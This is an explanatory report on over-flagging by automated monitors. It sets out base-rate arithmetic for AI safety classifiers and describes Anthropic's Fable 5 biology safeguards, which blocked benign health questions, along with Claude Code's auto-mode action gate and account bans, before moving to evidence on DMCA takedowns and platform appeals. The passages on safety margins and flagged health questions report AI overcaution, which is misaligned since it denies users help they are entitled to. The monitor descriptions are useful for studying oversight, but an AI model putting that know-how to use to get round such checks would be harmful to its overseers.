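# Over-flagging and unequal error costs in automated AI monitoring

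## What is over-flagging, and why do rare harms make it hard to avoid?

Companies that run AI models use automated monitors to check what people ask, what the models answer, and what AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) do. In this report, a monitor is any automated system that makes one or more of these checks and can trigger a response, such as withholding an answer or closing an account. A flag marks an item as suspect. Over-flagging means flagging more harmless items than a fair weighing of false alarms against missed harms would justify. Websites have had a similar problem since 1998, when US copyright law gave them a strong reason to take down users' uploads on request.

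In June 2026 a researcher typed "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" into Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest AI model. A safeguard aimed at cybersecurity, biology and chemistry flagged the question, and the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 questions of the sort people put to search engines, and 243 of them were flagged and passed to the weaker model in the same way. Fable 5 fully answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" and "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?", but the same question about low blood pressure went to Opus 4.8. The researchers had nobody independently judge whether the questions were harmless, though it is hard to imagine a dangerous use for the one about ovarian cancer. They also did not record Opus 4.8's answers, so a real patient might still have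 received a decent reply.

### The two errors

Most monitors rest on a classifier, a model that scores each item for how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags whatever scores above it. That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Truly harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Correct flag | False positive |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (a miss) | Correct pass |

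The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, calculated from the right-hand column alone. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, calculated from the top row. People often confuse these two numbers, which can differ enormously. The base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, connects them.

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but flags more harmless items, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier can catch more harm while flagging fewer harmless items. Developers sometimes decide how many refusals they will tolerate, then set the threshold to match. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got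 through.

The two errors usually hurt different people. A false positive hurts someone who asked a harmless question, while a miss hurts whoever the undetected harm reaches.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, each a request and its answer, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful exchanges a day, of which the monitor catches 90.

The other 9,999,900 exchanges are harmless. At a false positive rate of 0.38% the monitor also flags about 38,000 of those. It has now flagged 38,090 exchanges in all, of which 90 are harmful, for a precision of about 0.24%. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a large improvement, it flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges and precision rises to about 1.8%. Roughly one flag in 57 is right. (The two rates are borrowed from shares of traffic that Anthropic's classifiers refused, the higher from Sharma and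 colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and the lower from Cunningham and colleagues; the base rate is an assumption.)

Writing *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of harmful items caught and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, *f* dominates the denominator and *d* hardly matters. If a monitor caught all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 90, with the same false positive rate of 0.05%, its precision would rise only from about 1.8% to about 2.0%. The original monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, some 55 times lower, for half of its flags to be right.

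| False positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged per day | Harmful exchanges flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 90 | about 0.24% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 90 | about 1.8% |
| 0.0009% | about 90 | 90 | about 50% |

Precision also depends on how common harmful exchanges are where the monitor runs. If 1 exchange in 100 were harmful, the monitor with the 0.38% rate would have a precision of just over 70%, with no change to the classifier. So a developer who tests a monitor on a collection full of harmful examples learns very little about how often its flags will be right in ordinary use.

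The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software flags all 20 of those records, a third of its alarms are false if it also flags 1 in every 100,000 harmless records. If it flags 1 in every 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. He did not expect the problem to ease over time, because faster computers would produce more harmless records and break-ins were unlikely to increase as quickly.

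Axelsson worried about how false alarms would affect the security officer who has to respond to them. Studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested that operators lose trust in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, although he noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. When an AI monitor blocks automatically, no officer handles its alarms, so the false ones affect users instead, and the people running the monitor may never notice.

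Whether a precision of 1.8% is acceptable depends on the consequences of flags and misses. Stopping 56 harmless exchanges for each harmful one could be worthwhile if each stop delays somebody by ten seconds and a miss might help somebody build a weapon. The same ratio looks terrible if each flag closes an account. Unflagged exchanges are also very safe on average. In the example, only 10 of nearly 10 million are harmful, or one in a million. But exchanges were already safe on average before monitoring, because harm was rare.

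### Mistakes, broad rules and safety margins

The word "over-flagging" gets attached to three different things, and Fable 5's biology safeguards involved all of them.

One is a classifier mistake. No sensible written rule would block a question about blue lips and low blood pressure while allowing the one about high blood pressure. The classifier most likely scored the two similar questions differently, and the threshold fell between their scores.

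Another cause of over-flagging is a rule that covers too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Under that rule, the flag on the ovarian cancer question was probably correct, and a more accurate classifier would have flagged it too. To narrow the rule, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from forbidden content, to add detailed exceptions for benign uses. It then retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks (cases where the system sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it) fell by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked because the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon. An honest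 vaccine researcher therefore still gets flagged by a classifier that is working as Anthropic intended.

A developer may also use a safety margin, which means deliberately blocking requests it thinks are probably benign in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers set to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign", with a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Part of the case for a margin is that it helps protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model's safeguards. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches the harmless material in the margin, while the dangerous material is still further in.

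Anthropic uses "false positive" for all of these. It defines the term as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and applies it both to biology users blocked by the launch rule and to requests caught in the margin. This makes sense from the user's side, because the question is blocked either way, but it makes a reported fall in false positives hard to interpret. Better training data fixes the classifier's mistakes but not a rule that is too broad. A margin counts as over-flagging only if it is wider than the costs of the two errors justify, and deciding that requires a judgement about those costs, not just an examination of the classifier.

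### Takedown systems

Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects online services from paying damages for their users' copyright infringement if they cooperate with copyright owners. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps. A copyright owner or agent sends a takedown notice that identifies the work and the material and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The service must remove the material "expeditiously", without a court first reviewing the claim, and promptly tell the user who posted it. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice with a name, address and telephone number, a statement under penalty of perjury, and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The service must then restore the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the copyright owner reports having sued the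 user in the meantime. A service may ignore a takedown notice, but it then risks losing its protection.

Congress wrote those steps for individual complaints, and they still work roughly that way at many small services. Other services receive notices written by software. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), a summary of a large study of takedown practice, illustrates the difference with two Google services. In the same six months, web search received over 108 million requests and image search received 33,409. The summary also distinguishes automated notices, which still follow the statute, from filters that platforms adopt voluntarily and that go beyond what the statute requires.

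YouTube's Content ID is the best-known filter of that voluntary kind. It compares uploaded videos with material in its database and automatically generates a claim when it finds a match. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that the copyright owner decides in advance whether a claim blocks the video, runs advertisements on it, or just tracks its viewing figures, and can choose different settings for different countries. A claim is separate from a legal removal request and usually does not affect the uploader's account. The uploader can dispute it, but YouTube does not mediate, and if the owner answers an unfounded dispute with a valid removal request, the account gets a copyright strike. A claim can also be wrong when the match is accurate, since US law permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. This is the problem of the broad rule again,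 because the software detects copying but does not determine whether it was lawful.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers all illegal content, not only copyright infringement, as well as removals that platforms make under their own terms of service. Hosting services must provide a channel through which anyone can send a notice, and a service can lose its protection from liability if it fails to act promptly on a precise enough notice. When a service restricts something, it must give the affected user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. All but the smallest online platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not decide those complaints by automation alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions do not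 bind the platform, or to court. Unlike the DMCA, the DSA sets no deadline for restoring material. Services that use automated moderation must publish indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate.

### AI monitors

The most familiar AI monitors are classifiers that check requests and answers. Anthropic runs them on every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each answer as the model writes it. It reads the answer together with the request, because a coded answer can look innocent on its own. A first classifier, which needs very little computing because it reuses the model's own internal activity, screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger one. This partly avoids the base-rate problem. In the example service, 550,000 exchanges would go to the second check, and if all 100 harmful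 ones were among them, the base rate there would be 1 in 5,500 instead of 1 in 100,000. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only uses some extra computing and doesn't block the user's answer.

An action gate checks what an AI agent is about to do and can stop it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has one called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions such as reading files or editing inside the project folder go through without a classifier check, while most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches from the shared remote copy of the code,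 the gate should block the deletion, since the user may have meant only the local ones. The agent then receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14. In late October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

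Account-level monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across many exchanges, often after the fact, and can lead to a ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the grounds for a ban and directs banned users to an appeal form. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off the Argentine financial technology firm Belo, which lost access to more than 60 accounts at once, along with its staff's conversation histories and integrations. Anthropic's email, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, attributed the decision to "a high volume of signals" from automated systems and added that staff had reviewed them. It did not name the rule Belo was accused of breaking. Access was restored after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026).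 By then, Belo's Pato Molina had complained publicly on X. Molina called the ban a false positive. If Molina was right, the human reviewers failed to catch the automated systems' error, and one wrong decision stopped the work of some 60 people.

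## How often do automated takedown systems remove lawful material?

Nobody knows exactly what share of the material removed by automated takedown systems is lawful. Measuring it would require a random sample of everything platforms removed and a court ruling on each item, which no researcher has had. Instead, some researchers audit takedown notices to check whether the claims in them make sense. Others post a harmless text or video, send a false complaint about it, and see whether it is removed. The error rates they report range from about 4% to 70%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they count as an error.

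### Notices written by software

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield carried out the best-known audit as part of *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), the large study that WILMap summarised. They obtained the notices that Lumen, a public archive, held for May to October 2013. The 288,675 notices contained 108 million requests, because one notice can list hundreds of links and each link counts as a separate request. Nearly all the requests were sent to Google's web search.

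The researchers drew 1,826 requests at random, all of which appeared to come from automated systems. They and a team of law students then read each one, opened the link if it still worked, and compared what they found with the work the sender wanted to protect.

In 4.2% of requests, the reported material clearly did not match the copyrighted work. The British record industry's trade body, acting for the singer Usher, reported a copy of the film *The House of Usher*. An agent protecting HBO's series *Girls* reported an episode of *New Girl*. Another HBO request, about the series *Newsroom*, targeted an e-book in Dutch. At that rate, the full set of 108 million requests would include about 4.5 million mismatches.

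The researchers also counted a much broader group of "questionable" requests, which came to 28.4%. Requests got into this group for several reasons, and some had more than one:

- 15.4% might not have met the statute's requirements, usually because the link led to a page of search results or because the sender had not identified any particular work.
- 7.3% targeted something that might be lawful unlicensed copying, which US law calls fair use. Many of these were remixes, mashups and cover versions.
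- 2.3% seemed to concern something other than copyright, such as a trademark.

*Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), the peer-reviewed version, reports a questionable share of 31%. The figures "nearly 30%" and "almost a third" both come from this one sample.

### What the 30% means

Critics on the rightsholders' side soon attacked the figure, complaining that press reports described a review of 108 million notices when the researchers had read fewer than 2,000 requests from that collection. The complaint is fair to make about the press, but it is a weak objection to the study because a random sample of 1,826 gives a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, however large the collection.

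Their complaint about fair use is stronger. Urban and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do a full fair-use analysis of any request, which would need facts about the use that a coder looking at a web page doesn't have. They flagged requests with features that weigh towards fair use, and they describe the questionable requests as ones that would benefit from human review. The 28.4% figure is therefore the share of requests that were questionable, not the share that targeted lawful material.

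The 4.2% mismatch rate doesn't measure how often lawful material was removed either, although people often treat it as the most solid part of the finding. In one mismatch, an agent for Paramount was trying to protect *An Officer and a Gentleman* and reported a copy of *Anchorman*, which Paramount also owned. If the copy was pirated, the request was defective, but removing the copy harmed nobody with a right to complain. This could be true of many of the mismatches, since over two-thirds of the sampled requests targeted torrent and file-search sites. The audit's closest figure to a rate for lawful material is the 7.3% for possible fair use. That could be too high, because some of those uses would lose in court, or too low, because some of the mismatched links will have led to lawful pages.

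The audit may also have missed errors. In 26% of cases, the coders could not examine the targeted material because it, or the page it was on, was gone. They assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld from Lumen some of the notices it had rejected, which were presumably worse than average.

Google helped fund the study through a gift to the American Assembly, the institute at Columbia University where Karaganis worked. Google also received nearly all the notices and had an obvious interest in hearing that senders were careless. The researchers report that neither Google nor their other funder, the Sloan Foundation, saw the methods or results before publication, and they offered their coded data to anyone who asked. The funding matters little for the mismatches, which anyone can look up in the archive by notice number, but it matters more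 for fair use, where a sympathetic coder could sway many borderline cases.

Software can check far more notices than law students can, but only for simpler faults. Seng (2021), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, parsed over three million notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015. Almost all of them had the signature and sworn statements the law requires. At least 5.5% had no description of the copyrighted work, and at least 9.8% had empty requests, named the wrong site or gave inactive addresses. Seng counted whole notices, so these rates can't be compared directly with rates per request. They also don't measure how often the targeted material was lawful, because a notice can target a pirated film or a lawful parody whether or not it is filled in correctly.

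Both audits show how little checking some senders did. Four large file-sharing sites shut down in 2012, yet in Urban and colleagues' figures for the following year, one agent, MarkMonitor's DtecNet, still accounted for 57,555 requests about them. Reporting dead links doesn't harm anyone's speech, but a sender that misses a site's closure is also unlikely to recognize fair use.

### People made more mistakes than bots

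Automation is probably not the only cause of questionable requests. In the same study's second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, 70.2% were questionable, though most senders were individuals and small businesses who apparently wrote their notices by hand.

One person in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the sampled requests. Miller was involved in an online dispute over modelling photographs, and most of the requests complained about message-board posts that Miller considered defamatory or threatening. None was a proper copyright complaint. Without Miller's requests, the share of questionable requests falls to 36.8%.

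Even 36.8% is higher than the 28.4% for web search, and the two groups differ more than those figures suggest because they made different mistakes. The bots mostly failed to identify material properly, while the people mostly had a bad claim. Some people wanted a photograph removed because they were in it, but that is a privacy complaint, and the photographer usually owns the copyright. Others were businesses objecting to a competitor's use of a product photo. A French theme park company wanted an image removed because it no longer matched the company's branding. Excluding Miller, about 34% of image requests had a doubtful claim of this general kind, counting possible fair use. In web search, possible fair use and non-copyright complaints together made up less than 10% of requests.

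The image requests were also more likely to affect ordinary speech. Again excluding Miller, about a quarter targeted social media and another 16% personal websites or blogs. Of the requests that raised a possible fair use, over half targeted news sites.

An older audit points the same way. Urban and Laura Quilter went through all 876 notices that the archive, then called Chilling Effects, received between January 2002 and August 2005, when people still wrote and reviewed most notices individually. They found that 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim. Adding notices with significant faults of form takes the total to 37%, the figure that Seng quotes. So around a third of notices looked doubtful before the bots arrived. (The archive depended on voluntary submissions, so those 876 may not have been typical.)

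Automation's effect was on volume. At a mismatch rate of 4.2%, the bots' mismatched requests alone outnumber all the requests image search received in the same six months by more than 130 to 1. A careless person can also send many requests. Miller sent Google nearly a million in that period, most of them to web search and outside the copyright channel.

### How often platforms complied

A bad notice removes material only if the platform acts on it. Google told Urban and colleagues that it had removed 58.8% of the links in the image-search requests, but only about 30% of those requests raised no questions. Even if Google granted all of that 30%, the other 29 percentage points must have come from questionable requests, so it granted at least two in five of those. It also turned down more than 40% of all requests, so its staff or software was catching many of the questionable ones.

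Search engines complied with requests much more often. Google's own figures, which Seng collects, put its takedown rate at 97.5% for 2011 and 2012 and above 98% in 2015. If 28.4% of requests were questionable and Google refused only 2.5% of all requests, then at least nine in ten questionable requests succeeded. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from slightly different years. Microsoft's Bing reported a rate of 99.77% for late 2018. Twitter's rate was lower, at 61.8% in late 2013 and 74% two years later.

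Four of the services that Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed reported removing everything they received a notice about. Most of the services in the study said they took material down when in doubt, to avoid liability. But some smaller services that read notices by hand published rejection rates above 50%.

Researchers who plant takedown notices choose the material themselves, so they know whether it is lawful. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes a test by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which uploaded an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli to ten Dutch internet providers. The page gave the date in its opening line and stated at the bottom that the work was in the public domain. The group then used a Hotmail address to complain, as a lawyer for an invented "E.D. Dekkers society", that the page infringed the society's copyright.

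Seven of the ten providers took the text down, one within three hours. Another provider, without being asked, sent the complainant its customer's full address, telephone number and year of birth. Two providers used a questionnaire that asked the complainant for identification and proof. Bits of Freedom filled it in with a fake address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, and both providers accepted it.

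Of the three providers that left the text up, only XS4ALL showed any sign of having looked at the page, and it pointed out that the author was long dead. Another distrusted the Hotmail address and asked for proof that the society existed. The third never dealt with the complaint.

Bits of Freedom had decided in advance that its fictional customer would never reply to the providers, whereas a real customer might have objected in time to prevent a removal. The test covered only ten providers in 2004, and staff rather than software made the decisions. The 70% figure is the chance that one of these providers would act on a false complaint, not the share of complaints that are false.

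The idea came from a smaller test the year before. Ahlert, Marsden and Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* with one British and one American provider and complained on behalf of an invented Mill foundation. According to Nas, the British provider removed the text within 24 hours. The American provider first asked for a declaration of good faith, as US law requires. The researchers stopped there because making the declaration would have been fraudulent, so it is not known what the provider would have done next. There was no sign that its staff had looked at the page.

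Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Black Box Tinkering*, tested whether sites left infringing material up and whether they took lawful material down. In 2013 they made matched pairs of clips and uploaded them to Israeli sites. One pair, for instance, had copyrighted music over original footage in one clip and the footage alone in the other. Half of the video sites removed infringing clips after receiving a notice, compared with 12.5% of the image sites. Some sites also removed clips that infringed nothing. The sites as a group made both errors, which is evidence against the idea that wrongful removals are just a side effect of thorough enforcement.

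### One mistake in a matching database

A wrong takedown notice usually affects only the links it lists, but one wrong decision in a matching database can cause hundreds of removals because the software applies it to every copy it finds.

The clearest example, which does not involve copyright, is a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia posted in September 2020. It showed the national police crest, redrawn with three officers beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed it sixteen months later. The Oversight Board, which reviews disputed moderation decisions at Facebook's owner, Meta, describes what happened in its ruling *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break its rules. It converts each image into a string of data called a hash, and software compares posts with the stored hashes. Depending on the settings, the software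 can check only new uploads or search old posts as well. A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon into a bank for criminal organisations. Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image went into that kind of bank, but this safeguard failed.

Users appealed 215 of the resulting removals and won 210 of those appeals, which gives the Board's figure of 98%. All of these appeals concerned a single image, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for Meta's banks in general. Meta eventually accepted that the cartoon broke none of its rules, which means the reviewers who rejected the other five appeals were wrong. One of those five came from the user whose case reached the Board. Meta had upheld that removal under a different rule, and later admitted that this was also a mistake.

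The successful appeals triggered an alert, as intended, to a Meta engineering team at around the time the user's post came down. But the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts only after that.

This also means that the accuracy of a bank's entries is a poor guide to the accuracy of its removals. Suppose a hypothetical bank holds 999 correct images that each match 10 posts, and one popular cartoon, added by mistake, that matches 10,000. About half of the removals would be wrong, even though 99.9% of the entries are right. An audit of randomly chosen entries would probably miss the problem, while an audit of randomly chosen removals would find it almost at once.

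The Board asked Meta to publish error rates for its banks, broken down by policy. Meta declined in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023. It argued that figures for individual banks would be confusing without context, since a later stage of moderation may correct an earlier error. In the cartoon case, the later stage was the appeal alert, which Meta did not act on for a month. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a banked image after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can recheck it. This would probably have triggered a review of the cartoon long before the 210th successful appeal.

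### Five billion requests

The hand-checked samples are now old, and the volume of removal requests has since grown enormously. Google Search processed more than five billion requests in 2025, or nearly 10,000 a minute, according to *A DMCA “Bot War”*, an article on the piracy news site TorrentFreak. Link-Busters, an agent for book publishers, sent 3.2 billion of them.

Google removed about 54% of the reported links. It took no action on about 3%, and another 8% were duplicates. The remaining 35% or so, over 1.7 billion links, were not in Google's index. Google puts such links on a blocklist so that they never appear in its results. The bots that send the reports often find or predict the new addresses of pirate sites before Google has found them. A mistake would be very hard to spot, because the owner of a lawful page would not see it drop out of search results where it had never appeared.

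The 4.2% mismatch rate can't be extrapolated to the five billion requests because the mix of senders has changed so much. Link-Busters, which TorrentFreak thinks has a good record, concentrates on a narrow set of sites, mostly unauthorised online libraries. Other senders still report Wikipedia entries, dictionaries and government websites. Google usually catches these errors when the site is well known, but may miss them when it is obscure.

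The main rates, sorted by what each counts as an error, are these:

| What counts as an error | Source | Material checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted material clearly does not match the named work | Urban and colleagues | Web search requests, 2013 | 4.2% |
| Possible fair use | Urban and colleagues | Web search requests, 2013 | 7.3% |
| Any clear question about validity | Urban and colleagues | Web search requests, 2013 | 28.4% |
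| Possible fair use | Urban and colleagues | Image search requests, 2013, without the largest sender | 11.6% |
| Any clear question about validity | Urban and colleagues | Image search requests, 2013 | 70.2%, or 36.8% without the largest sender |
| Serious question about the copyright claim | Urban and Quilter | 876 notices, 2002–2005 | 31% |
| No description of the copyrighted work | Seng | Notices to Google, 2011–2015 | at least 5.5% |
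| Empty request, wrong site or inactive address | Seng | Notices to Google, 2011–2015 | at least 9.8% |
| Provider removes a public-domain text after a false complaint | Nas | Ten Dutch providers, 2004 | 7 of 10 |

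## Why do so few people contest a removal, and what do appeal figures reveal?

US copyright law lets users contest a removal by sending the service a counter-notice, but hardly anyone does. In a 2016 study, Urban and colleagues questioned 29 online services, along with copyright owners and the agents who send notices for them. Only one respondent reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many reported none, including some large services that handled thousands of takedown notices.

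Nine of the 29 services received fewer than 100 notices a year, so it is not surprising if they never received a counter-notice. Receiving none is much more surprising for a service that got thousands of notices, unless those notices were far more accurate than the ones Google was getting at the time.

Some people can't use the procedure. A search engine has no duty to forward a complaint to the page's owner or to accept a counter-notice. The owners of the pages named in the study's web-search requests therefore had no statutory right to contest those requests, and many probably never knew about them.

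### Why users stay silent

The services mostly blamed fear for how few users contest a removal. A user who sends a counter-notice may be sued, and damages can reach $150,000 for each work infringed. One service called counter-notices irrelevant in nearly all cases because the typical notice is so threatening that users "are too afraid". Several were reluctant to encourage users to fight even a clearly invalid notice, since the user might face a media company's lawyers. One copyright owner agreed that the two sides were badly mismatched.

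Having to disclose a name and address can also be dangerous. One respondent described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands filed complaints about their ex-wives' pictures to try to find out where they lived. According to Google's *Submit a copyright counter notification*, a lawyer can file on a YouTube user's behalf, but this only helps people who can find and pay one.

Many users also know little or no copyright law, so they can't judge whether they would win or how much they are risking. Under the statute, even users who are confident must wait at least ten business days to get their material back, although some large services removed material within minutes of a notice. John McCain's presidential campaign faced this delay in October 2008, when YouTube took down several of the campaign's commercials shortly before the election.

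The wait may not even end in a restoration. Many services write terms that free them from any duty to put material back, and some feared losing their legal protection if they did. (One copyright owner had the opposite impression, that most services restore material without considering whether the counter-notice has any merit.)

All of this evidence is second-hand, because Urban and colleagues asked services and copyright owners about users rather than asking users themselves. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed social media creators in the EU and found a similar fear. Most of the creators censored themselves, avoided certain material or changed their work before posting it, partly because they expected punishment and could not use appeals. Appeal statistics do not capture this effect, because creators cannot appeal the removal of a video they never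 uploaded.

### Pirates and third strikes

Copyright owners, by contrast, complained that pirates abuse counter-notices. One sender had received seven counter-notices in two years, after sending nearly 9,000 notices to Google. Five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that knew the sender would never sue them there. An enforcement agent said a similar problem had happened "a couple times" with new films on YouTube. An uploader in Ukraine would claim to hold worldwide distribution rights, and the agent would have ten days to sue in a Ukrainian court or the film would go back up.

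These are anecdotes about very few cases, but the mechanism is plausible. The threat of a US lawsuit frightens an honest user in Ohio much more than a pirate site in Kyiv, so pirates may be overrepresented among the few people who send counter-notices. Even so, the sender who received seven counter-notices admitted that two resulted from its own administrative errors.

Users contest more removals when they have more to lose. Most services give an account a "strike" for each notice and close it after too many, and a valid counter-notice usually cancels the strike. One service that closed accounts permanently after three strikes said that users typically ignored the first two notices and became much more eager to send counter-notices at the third. Some of those users presumably had a good answer to the earlier notices but didn't bother to give it. Others may have had no good answer to any of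 them and wanted to save the account.

The official counts also leave out informal ways to fight a removal. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) describes how some YouTube creators publish videos about the claims against them. This can work, as Urban and colleagues found that bad publicity was the usual reason copyright owners withdrew a notice on their own initiative.

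### The current figures

YouTube now publishes the most detailed figures. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, uploaders disputed 0.51% of that year's claims and won 67% of the disputes. They sent counter-notices against a much larger share, 9.9% (about 267,000), of the removals requested through YouTube's public web form, which anyone can use to send a takedown notice.

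Counter-notices are not rare everywhere. The rate for YouTube's web form was 5.2% in the first half of 2021, which Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* considered very high compared with other hosts. The article attributed this to an easier procedure and users who know more about copyright. By the second half of 2023, the rate was over 7%, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

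Uploaders contest web-form removals nearly twenty times as often as Content ID claims. One reason is that they lose more. A web-form removal takes the video down and puts a strike on the account, while more than 90% of Content ID claims leave the video up and redirect its advertising money, which matters little to someone whose videos earn nothing. Another reason is that the web form attracts worse requests. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests sent through it in 2025 to be probable false claims of ownership, a rate over ten times higher than for its other copyright tools. We can't tell from the dispute rates how much each reason contributes.

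In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The rate for manual claims may be higher because people make more mistakes than the software, or because they handle harder cases.

In Europe, the Digital Services Act has produced much larger numbers of complaints. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million decisions that users contested through platforms' own complaint systems, of which the platforms reversed 30%. Few of these cases are about the law, since platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms and conditions, much as AI developers do when they enforce a usage policy. Users might have complained even more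 if it were easier. The Commission has preliminarily found, as Weatherbed reported for The Verge, that Meta puts "confusing" obstacles in the way of users who want to challenge a decision.

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the outside bodies certified to hear DSA disputes, and it covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. According to its *Transparency Report*, it made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform had not supplied the material in dispute, so the Centre found for the user by default. It examined the material in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, or 59%. Including the defaults would raise the reversal rate to 88%.

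The 59% covers more than wrongful removals. More than 2,100 of the cases the Centre examined were complaints that a platform had left harmful material up, and the Centre agreed with 63% of them. It reversed 52% of nearly 600 removals, including that of an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. It also reversed 35% of the fewer than 150 account suspensions it could examine.

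Among AI developers, Anthropic (2026) publishes comparable totals on its Transparency Hub. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans.

| System and period | Decisions | Contested | Reversed, as a share of those contested |
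|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Content ID, 2025 | 2.5 billion claims | 12.8 million (0.51%) | 67% |
| YouTube web form, 2025 | about 2.7 million removals | about 267,000 (9.9%) | – |
| Platforms' own complaint systems under the DSA, first two years | – | 165 million | 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026, material examined | – | 2,907 | 59% |
| Anthropic account bans, July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 (3.6%) | about 3% |
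| Anthropic account bans, January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 (3.5%) | about 11% |

### From reversals to an error rate

This table doesn't show how often Content ID claims are wrong, because the people who dispute a claim are not a random sample of the people who receive one. Uploaders dispute only about one claim in 200, and they win two-thirds of those disputes. From these figures we can't conclude that the other 199 claims are correct, as a defender of Content ID might, or that most claims are wrong, as a critic might.

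The missing number is the share of wronged users who dispute. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, which is 0.35% of all Content ID claims. If every wronged user had disputed and won, and nobody else had, then 0.35% of claims were wrong. But suppose that only one wronged user in ten disputes. Then there were ten times as many wrong claims, or about 3.5% of the total. If only one in fifty disputes, about 17% of claims were wrong, which is more than 400 million in a single year. The formula is simple:

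share of claims that were wrong = share of claims reversed / share of wronged users who dispute

Nobody knows the second share, so "one in ten" and "one in fifty" are illustrations rather than estimates. It could easily be low, because most uploaders lose little from a claim. EFF, a US digital rights group, argues that creators also find the process confusing and fear that they could eventually lose their channel if they dispute a claim. That fear has some basis, since a dispute can end in a strike.

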